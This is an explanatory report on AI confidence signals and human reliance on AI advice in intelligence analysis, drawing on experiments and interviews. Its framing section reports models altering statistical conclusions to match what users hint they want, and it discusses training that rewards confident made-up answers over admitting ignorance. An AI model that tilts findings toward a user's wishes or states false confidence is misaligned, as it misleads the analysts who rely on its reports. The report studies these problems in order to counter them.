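Where word probabilities are available, they can still be a far better signal than the confidence a model states when asked. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) showed food photographs to small models that read both images and text, and asked them to choose among four dishes. Across 19 levels and types of image damage, the word probabilities of a model with two billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.56 for its stated confidence. For a compressed model with seven billion parameters, the figures were 0.98 and 0.69.

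Compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, damaged the smaller model's confidence signals more than its answers. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.8%, while the AUROC of the word probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The compressed model also often left out the confidence figure it was supposed to give. If a supplier compressed a model without telling its customers, checking accuracy alone would probably miss the change. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes similar earlier findings for text models, where compression had the worst effects on cases in which the original model was already uncertain.

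### Confidence stated in words or numbers

A chatbot's statement of how sure it is is generated text like the rest of its output, and need not be based on the model's word probabilities. A percentage is easier to test than a phrase such as "fairly confident", and it is better to ask for it after the answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that ratings given after answering separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before.

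Models tend to give their confidence as round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of five, compared with 61% for models that reason at length before answering. Across six sets of questions, the study's 11 models gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

The problem is larger on difficult questions than that nine-point gap suggests. The models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which they found easy, and overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests. Michael and colleagues also asked them to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance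 was below 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true chance was 92%. Their stated confidence rose with the margin, but much less than the true chance did. This is a problem for intelligence analysts, who most need low confidence to warn them on the hardest questions.

On this test, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

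Newer models vary just as widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, on subjects ranging from arithmetic to the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Someone who guessed every answer and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was among Google's newest, came last with 0.367.

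The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the large models' lead comes from getting more answers right. Even so, an agency that moves a task from a large model to a cheaper one in the same family shouldn't assume that the stated confidence means the same thing.

A model can also greatly overstate its chances of solving problems and still rank the problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 unsuitable ones. For the remaining 87, its average stated chance was 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). Its estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71, and it settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

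Selection probably explains part of this overconfidence. A model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. An analyst creates the same effect by asking a model to choose the most promising leads from a large pile. The ranking may help the analyst decide which lead to follow first, but the model's percentages for those leads will probably be too high.

A small drop in a model's stated confidence can accompany a larger drop in accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that for GPT-4o and o1, both since superseded, a 10-point drop in stated confidence came with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. A unit can check its own baseline test for the same pattern before deciding how to treat an answer marked 85% rather than 95%.

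### How training affects calibration

Language models often start out well calibrated. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and is penalized more heavily the less probability it gave to the words that actually came next. A consistently overconfident model could reduce this penalty just by lowering its confidence, so training tends to remove that kind of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

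Later stages train the model for other goals. In training on human preferences, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they chose. People often choose answers that sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a plausible made-up answer can therefore earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) examined models after a common form of preference training and found that their accuracy was well below their predicted probability when confidence was medium or high. Temperature scaling corrected only part of the gap.

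Preference training may make word probabilities less reliable to a greater degree than it does stated confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites research in which the confidence that preference-trained models stated was more reliable than their word probabilities. This fits poorly with the results from Ferdous, where stated confidence was much the weaker signal, though those models were small and worked with images. A unit with access to both signals should test both.

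Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found severe overconfidence in models trained for accuracy alone and in models trained only to follow instructions. One small instruction-trained model answered 14% of mathematics questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.77, which means it stated about 90% confidence on average.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so models score higher if they always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

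Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2.

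The incentive to guess is clearly real, but it is harder to say how much it contributes to false answers. Measuring this directly would require training the same model under both scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also identify a cause of false answers that doesn't come from scoring. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Similarly, what an obscure plant produces is often a fact that appears rarely in the training text and can't be inferred from a pattern.

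An analyst can tell a model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and otherwise to write "insufficient evidence". The unit should test this instruction before relying on it, because a model that is poor at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones will decline some questions it would have answered correctly and answer some it gets wrong.

### Agreement among repeated answers

An analyst can also ask a model the same question several times, in separate sessions, and see how often the answers match. This works with any chatbot and requires only time and the price of the extra queries. The model has to run with some randomness, or the answers will match automatically.

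*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which belongs to one answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of a model's predictions over all possible answers. Repetition gives an estimate of that spread. The difficulty is that a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, then

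semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times what a plant makes. The model answers fertiliser six times, explosives three times and paint once, wording each answer differently. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 3.3. A program that compared only the wording would count ten different answers and return 3.3, which overstates the model's uncertainty about what the plant makes.

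A second language model usually groups the answers by checking whether two answers imply each other. It can make mistakes. For example, "ammonium nitrate" could belong with fertiliser or with explosives, and the entropy depends on where the second model puts it.

Comparing a model's repeated answers cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. When Sun and colleagues repeated their test five times, GPT-4o changed fewer than 2% of its answers from run to run, although it got roughly a third of them wrong. If the file contains a false report that the plant makes fertiliser, a model may repeat this in all ten sessions. Those ten answers count as one source, so an analyst should treat disagreement as a warning but not count agreement as corroboration.

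### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The unit chooses a target rate, such as 90%, and collects past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. For each case, it records the model's confidence in the correct answer.

Suppose there are 99 such images. The unit ranks the 99 figures from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that figure is 35%, the set for each new image will contain every label that the tool gives at least 35%. An image with 80% for "active" and 20% for "inactive" gets only "active". An image with 55% and 45% gets both labels, so the analyst knows that the tool can't rule out either one.

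If new cases resemble the old ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true label on average, however badly calibrated the tool's figures are. Poor figures only make the sets larger and less useful. The method can use a classifier's scores, stated percentages or how often each answer appears across repeated runs, but it works much better with a fixed list of labels than with free text.

The guarantee depends on the new cases resembling the old ones. Mathematicians call this condition exchangeability, which means that if the old and new cases were shuffled together, no one could tell from the order which were which. The guarantee also covers only the average across all cases, so sets that reach 90% overall can still miss the true label for many hazy images. When winter haze becomes more common, the sets' overall success rate falls, just as the tool's accuracy did, but the sets look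 no different. The unit could restore the guarantee by using a separate threshold for hazy images, provided it has enough hazy cases with known answers.

### When conditions change

An analyst would most like a tool's confidence to fall when the tool starts to fail. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained classifiers on ordinary data and then gave them altered data, including photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, and calibration got worse with every method they tried. When they gave images of a completely different kind to a classifier for handwritten digits, most methods still produced high confidence.

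Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but not on more heavily distorted ones. On one set of small photographs, a quarter of the distortions left a calibration error of 0.18 or more after scaling, compared with 0.29 or more without it. When researchers instead averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, the corresponding figure was 0.11. On advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. These models are long obsolete, but any correction learned under one set of conditions risks failing under others.

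In an earlier study, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous darkened the food photographs to 15% of their brightness and added noise. The two-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four dishes, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its word probabilities by only 6. A temperature fitted on undamaged images cut the calibration error on those images from 0.09 to almost nothing, but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 on the darkest ones.

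The size of the collapse is uncertain, because the follow-up study measured 60% accuracy for the same model at the same darkness, and each condition used only 100 photographs. In the follow-up, Ferdous also set a threshold on the word probabilities of the seven-billion-parameter model so that it would answer 90% of undamaged images. With the same threshold, it answered only 39% of the darkest images and got essentially all of those right. However, the smaller model, in compressed form, answered 65% of images with severe glare and got 18% of those wrong.

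So a model's confidence can fall at the right time, at least when the unit can read the model's word probabilities. In low light, the larger model's stated confidence was close to useless, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so an analyst who could see only the stated confidence would have had almost no warning.

Poor inputs can also distort a text model's confidence. Many tools search a collection of documents and give the model what they find. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested models on four sets of questions and found that contradictory or irrelevant documents tended to make them more overconfident. All-source analysts routinely work with conflicting reports, so a baseline test that uses only consistent, relevant documents would miss this effect.

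A change of language may harm calibration less than a gap in knowledge does. *Beyond Calibration* found only modest changes in calibration when researchers translated standard questions into Marathi, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 got somewhat worse at factual recall. The kind of error mattered more, with confidence lowest when a model's reasoning failed but still high when it invented facts. Low confidence is therefore more likely to alert an analyst to faulty reasoning than to an invented fact, such as a shipment that never took place.

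Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, and some of the improvement carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training on mathematics that also reduced calibration error on science and trivia questions, though noticeable errors remained. *Confidence Before Answering* reports that the gains from probes, small add-on models that estimate confidence from a model's internal workings, did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions. Confidence estimates based on agreement between answers may carry over better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that was fitted on some groups of languages and tested on others. Its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for word probabilities, although the change of language voided the method's formal guarantee.

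A drop in confidence is a good reason to check a tool, but steady confidence is weak evidence that the tool still works. The target-recognition program that the US Air Force tested in 2021 kept reporting 90% confidence while it was right about a quarter of the time. For severe low light, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model processes the image. The same approach would suit other changes that a unit can detect in the input, such as a new sensor or a report cut short by the software.

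### Asking the question in several framings

Sycophancy can also change a model's conclusion while the evidence stays the same. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) separates intelligence, a model's ability to reach the right conclusion, from integrity, its ability to hold that conclusion when the user hints at a preferred result.

The researchers invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, some of which merged. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and had no effect in the other three. Fourteen models analysed the data in response to three different requests. The neutral request asked them to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Most models answered each request 30 times, and all fourteen repeated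 the exercise with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to change their results most when the user wanted to find no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises in that case. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model is better both at finding alternative ways to analyse the data and at working out what the user wants to hear.

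There are reasons for caution about this trade-off. The study covers one kind of statistical task, and developers have since released newer models. "I want to show" could also be read as an instruction to argue one side, as a lawyer might give an assistant. Allen and Peterson measured integrity as the share of the neutral estimate that disappeared under pressure, so a model that wrongly found no effect under every request would count as perfectly stable. The shifts are harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew the true effect and the models' estimates moved away from it.

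Allen and Peterson recommend asking for the same analysis in neutral, confirming and disconfirming terms. An analyst could ask what the site is doing, then ask for help showing that it is active, and then for help showing that it is inactive. Each request should go to a fresh session with the same documents and end with the same question about the site's status. Repeating each request several times would help distinguish the effect of the framing from ordinary variation.

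Suppose the model concludes "active" in 8 of 10 neutral sessions, 10 of 10 confirming ones and 3 of 10 disconfirming ones. The full results show that the conclusion depends heavily on what the user seems to want, although the neutral sessions alone would have looked reassuring. The analyst should therefore set the conclusion aside and go back to the images and reports. If the model had concluded "active" in all 30 sessions, the analyst could rule out this weakness, though the model might still be wrong for another reason.

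### Signals for a tool with hidden internals

Most analysts will use tools whose internals they can't see. They can all ask the model how confident it is, repeat a question or reframe it, but the other signals are available only if the supplier chooses to display them.

| Signal | Usable when the internals are hidden? | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | Only if the software displays it | Ranking outputs, after correction on past cases | Can stay high on unfamiliar images |
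| Word probabilities | Only if the supplier passes them on | Ranking short answers | Written reasoning, fine-tuning and compression distort them |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Deciding what to check first, if a baseline test shows that it discriminates | Often too high on hard questions, and may not fall when the tool fails |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Yes | Finding unstable answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |
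| Semantic entropy | Yes, with a second model or a person to group the answers | Finding unstable answers in free text | Also misses repeated errors, and depends on the grouping |
| Conformal prediction sets | Yes, if the tool gives a figure for every label or the unit can repeat the question | Choosing among fixed labels when new cases resemble past ones | The guarantee lapses when conditions change |
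| Several framings | Yes | Finding conclusions that depend on the user's apparent wishes | A stable conclusion can still be wrong |

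## How analysts over-trust and under-trust AI

A confidence signal helps only if the analyst reacts to it sensibly, and people sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes too little. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error by an automated identification aid and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

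The Patriot accidents involved automation bias, and the *Vincennes* incident involved algorithm aversion. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, as when an analyst reports a site as active because the tool wrongly flagged it. It can also lead them to do nothing because the tool raised no alert. The site tool failed to flag 12 active sites in its baseline test, and an analyst who looks only at flagged sites would never examine them.

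### Recording the answer before and after the advice

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an analyst who agrees with a tool might have reached the same answer alone. This is one reason why how often analysts agree with a tool is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. Many experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer, show them the tool's output, and then ask for a final answer.

Suppose an analyst does this for the 200 past sites in the baseline test. The tool was right on 160 of them, and the analyst's first answers were right on 140.

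| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst agreed with the tool from the start | 116 | 16 |
| Analyst disagreed, then switched to the tool's answer | 22 | 6 |
| Analyst disagreed and kept the first answer | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

The analyst's final answers match the tool's on 160 sites, or 80%. That equals the tool's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the analyst relied on the tool well, because the two had already agreed on most of those sites. The 68 sites where they initially disagreed are the useful ones for measuring reliance. The tool was right on 44 of these, and the analyst rejected its answer on 22, an under-reliance rate of 50%. The analyst was right on the other 24 but switched to the tool's wrong answer on 6, an over-reliance rate of 25%. The analyst finished with 156 right answers, 16 more than without the tool but 4 fewer than the tool alone.

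These rates ignore the 16 sites where both were wrong from the start. The analyst's answer didn't change there, but the analyst probably became surer of it. Recording a probability before and after the advice would capture this. It also allows the unit to calculate the weight of advice, a measure that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

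An analyst who starts at 40%, sees the tool report 90% and moves to 60% has moved 20 of the 50 points toward the tool's figure, giving its advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The right weight depends on the tool. The site tool's 90% flags were right only 70% of the time, so a weight of 1 would be too high.

Chatbots are harder to study this way because an analyst may exchange twenty messages with one, so the advice doesn't arrive at a single moment. An early suggestion can also influence every later question. For such tools, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft and whether users check the output. They also suggest planting errors. A unit could insert one false statement into each of ten summaries and count how many its analysts catch.

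The before-and-after method may understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance. People who have just committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it than they would be in ordinary work, where they often see the tool's output first.

### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features partly or completely hidden.

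After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The text described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. There was no real algorithm, and the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

The estimated chance that people would switch answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, rose to 25% at intermediate levels, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Background was measured by a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

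That reading is plausible, but these figures measure how often people switched answers, and some switched to right answers. The drop at the top is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. These results don't show that a short course on AI will make a unit's analysts more gullible.

Self-confidence also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested made them more likely to follow it, but mainly if they already trusted AI more than average. Good test results may therefore do little to persuade an analyst who distrusts AI in general.

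In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

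These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people. The cadets made this mistake 20 times and the public 143 times, and Kahn and colleagues divided those counts by all the easier trials with AI advice, 516 and 1,592. The advice was right in roughly half of those trials, so nobody could make the mistake in them. A separate analysis covered only the 870 trials with wrong advice and complete data, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They are roughly double the original percentages, mostly because the denominator is smaller, and are a better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people.

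The results for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because the measure seems to count everyone who didn't switch after right advice, including those who already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But if about half of the cadets' 516 trials carried right advice, their 229 recorded rejections would be 89% of those trials. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so their first answer probably matched the right advice most of the time. In the site example, the same measure would count the 116 sites where analyst and tool were both right from the start as refusals.

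If first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), then cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them about half the time, and the public rejected it about four times in five. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that cadets may have been less averse to advice than the public after all.

The cadets also paid more attention to testing than the matched public did. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This is how one would want analysts to behave. Dislike of AI does not explain the cadets' behavior, because they scored slightly higher than the public on overall trust in AI, though they were much less inclined to agree that AI is more accurate than people.

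It is unclear whether West Point's training produced these differences. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Three years of using chatbots could have changed how readily people follow an AI, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The cadets were all studying at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the adjusted analysis did not account for nationality. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and its measure of aversion can't separate distrust of the tool from confidence in one's own answer.

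### Evidence from intelligence work

Identifying aircraft in seconds, as the cadets did, is quite different from weighing reports over days, as analysts do. Experiments with working analysts are scarce and difficult to run. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a British government booklet, describes the problems of moving technology from the laboratory into real work. Some of the people consulted for it asked whether they always needed "costly and disruptive scientific experimentation" to show that a tool works.

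Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance*, gave 458 participants three simulated intelligence tasks and an automated aid that used one of three schemes for annotating text. Participants who trusted the aid more performed better, but they may have come to trust it because they were doing well with it, so the result doesn't show that raising trust improves analysis.

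Interview studies come closer to analysts' actual work, but they usually have few participants. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, for example, draws on interviews with six analysts. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked American intelligence professionals to describe a time they gained or lost trust in an AI tool, and collected 30 incidents. *Trustable AI*, their early report on nine of these incidents from naval intelligence, describes five people who lost trust and four who gained it. All five losses involved difficulty understanding what the tool was doing, and three involved errors or false alarms.

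Such accounts can show how trust changes in practice, but not how often. People choose which incident to tell and may misremember it, and nobody can check whether the tool deserved the trust it gained or lost. The accounts are mainly useful here for showing whether the mechanisms found in experiments also occur in intelligence work.

### Why analysts accept wrong outputs

Readers tend to treat fluent writing as a sign of competence. With people, it often is, because a colleague who doesn't understand a subject usually writes about it badly. But a language model can describe an invented shipment as fluently and confidently as a real one. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models imitate the outward signs of expertise, such as citations and a structured layout, and that readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one.

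Time pressure also encourages reliance. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Some of this may have been reasonable, because those rounds could hide a feature that participants needed, which is a good reason to seek advice. Reliance becomes a problem when an analyst could check the output but has no time to, because how much the analyst relies on the tool then depends on the deadline.

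A long record of reliability also weakens checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who checks 50 outputs and finds no errors learns that checking rarely finds any, and will probably check less. If the tool then degrades, the analyst is less likely to catch its errors.

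Over time, people can lose the ability to check an AI tool's output. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) reports two cases from the interview study's data in which participants lost trust in a tool because colleagues could no longer recognise its mistakes. One participant said of the human specialists that "they aren't able to pick out errors". An agency might keep relying on human reviewers to catch errors long after they have lost the ability to do so.

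The first answer people see can act as an anchor, a starting point from which they later adjust too little. One of Dorton's participants needed a month or longer to work out an answer that an AI tool had already estimated. By the time the analysts gave their answer, with a range of uncertainty, people had "latched on to the AI output". A quick AI estimate can therefore influence readers even when the analyst never relied on it.

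### Why analysts reject right ones

The best-known explanation for algorithm aversion is that people are unforgiving when they see an algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

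One mistake is usually weak evidence about a tool's reliability. The site tool was right on 160 of 200 past sites, and one more error would lower its record from 80% to 79.6%. An analyst who abandons the tool over that error is reacting to how striking it was. A large drop in trust would be justified if the error suggested that something had changed, for example if the tool mislabelled a site that it had always got right in similar images.

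A visible error can also damage trust in the people who passed it on. Dorton and Harper describe a junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier who reported a dangerous aerial threat during exercises off Virginia. The officer in charge nearly put the ship on alert before realising that the threat could not be there. The software labelled every unidentified contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out, and the sailor, who didn't know this, trusted the label too much. As a result, the officer lost trust in the sailor and the whole watch section, and the sailor became afraid to make firm reports.

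Some rejection of AI tools has little to do with accuracy. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a guide to the questions AI developers should ask about their users, quotes a participant in the interview study who stopped relying on a tool after an incident. The participant might have regained trust by checking the tool's reports, but these took hours a day to read: "It was hard to find relevant information, so I used it less frequently". To an observer, this would look like algorithm aversion, but a better search page might have fixed it.

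Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with aversion to algorithms if people start with a good opinion of them and lose it when they see a mistake. However, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is the more worrying result for intelligence services, since experienced analysts have their own methods and good reason to be proud of them. It may not apply to a poor tool, which an expert would be right to discount.

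### How language models change people's confidence

An AI answer can change people's confidence more than their accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,364 people and analysed 1,161 of them, excluding those whose confidence ratings looked unreliable. Each participant answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave the percentage chance that each answer was right. One group could then revise its answers without help. A second group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 before revising, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence.

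| Group | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after | Overconfidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

Compared with the group that had no help, people who saw the model's answer were 5.6 points more accurate and 4.2 points more overconfident. Those who also saw its confidence were about 7 points more accurate and 7.6 points more overconfident. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was small enough to be chance, but the difference in overconfidence was not. Showing the model's confidence probably had this effect because the models nearly always reported high confidence, which seldom gave people a reason to doubt an answer.

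The harm was greatest when the model's confidence was relatively low. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or less were right only about half the time. Seeing one did not make people more accurate, but it increased their overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 if they also saw the stated confidence. Most readers take "85%" as an endorsement. When participants were also unsure, their accuracy fell by about 3 points and their overconfidence rose by about 20. People who were already confident hardly changed their answers, so the model had the most influence on those least able to judge whether it was right.

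All three models are now old, and a current model that states lower confidence when it should would probably mislead users less. But the experiment gives little reason to display an uncorrected confidence figure and hope that users will discount it. If the site unit's screen shows 90% for flags that are right 70% of the time, its analysts will probably be somewhat overconfident in those flags too.

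Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with users' estimates of whether the answers were right. Users who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy and were worse than the models' own confidence scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made users more confident but no better at this. When the researchers changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, users overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

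Hedges in everyday language can also help, and their wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

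Like percentages, hedges help an analyst decide what to check only if they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A unit can test this by comparing how often hedged and unhedged statements are correct.

### Does reducing over-trust create under-trust?

Managers sometimes worry that warning analysts about AI errors will put them off using AI at all. This can happen if the warning merely makes them more suspicious. Suppose the analyst with 156 right answers out of 200 becomes half as willing to switch to the tool's answer, whether its advice is right or wrong. The analyst follows wrong advice on 3 of 24 sites instead of 6, but accepts right advice on only 11 of 44 instead of 22. Over-reliance falls from 25% to 12.5%, under-reliance rises from 50% to 75%, and right answers drop to 148.

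The outcome is different if the analyst gets better at telling which advice to follow. An analyst who follows wrong advice on 3 of the 24 sites and accepts right advice on 33 of the 44 would have 170 right answers and make fewer errors of both kinds. Whether reducing one kind of error increases the other therefore depends on what the analyst learns from the warning.

Kahn and colleagues argue that heavy automation bias leaves little room for aversion, but that a lack of automation bias doesn't create aversion. The evidence fits this account reasonably well. Their cadets followed wrong advice much less than the public did but showed no more aversion, and the rough correction to the aversion figures suggests they may have shown less. In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges led people to agree with the AI less overall, yet their accuracy improved.

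None of this proves that training can reduce both errors in analysts. Kahn and colleagues compared two different groups rather than measuring the same cadets before and after a course. They expected the cadets to show less aversion than the public, but on their own measure the cadets did not. They conclude that the two problems may need separate solutions.

One of the naval accounts shows what a good solution might look like. A signals intelligence collector told Dorton and Harper about a tool that was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at classifying them. Knowing this, the collector used the tool to decide where to look but did not rely on it to identify the signals.

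### When calibrated trust is the wrong target

Everything so far assumes that reliance should match how often the tool is right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply this standard too widely. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips in the rain and is injured. The hiker's trust was well placed, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about.

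Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and the possible outcomes, even if they don't know the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they may not know what all the options are or what they should be trying to achieve. Calibration requires a right answer to compare the output with, and large-world problems often lack one. It also requires a fixed question, but working with an AI tool can change what a person believes and wants to find out.

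They also distinguish three levels of decision: what to choose, how to make that choice, and what the problem is and which goals matter. Relying on an AI recommendation is one way to make a choice, alongside following a rule, waiting, or taking a small, reversible step. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject advice has already settled the second and third levels for them.

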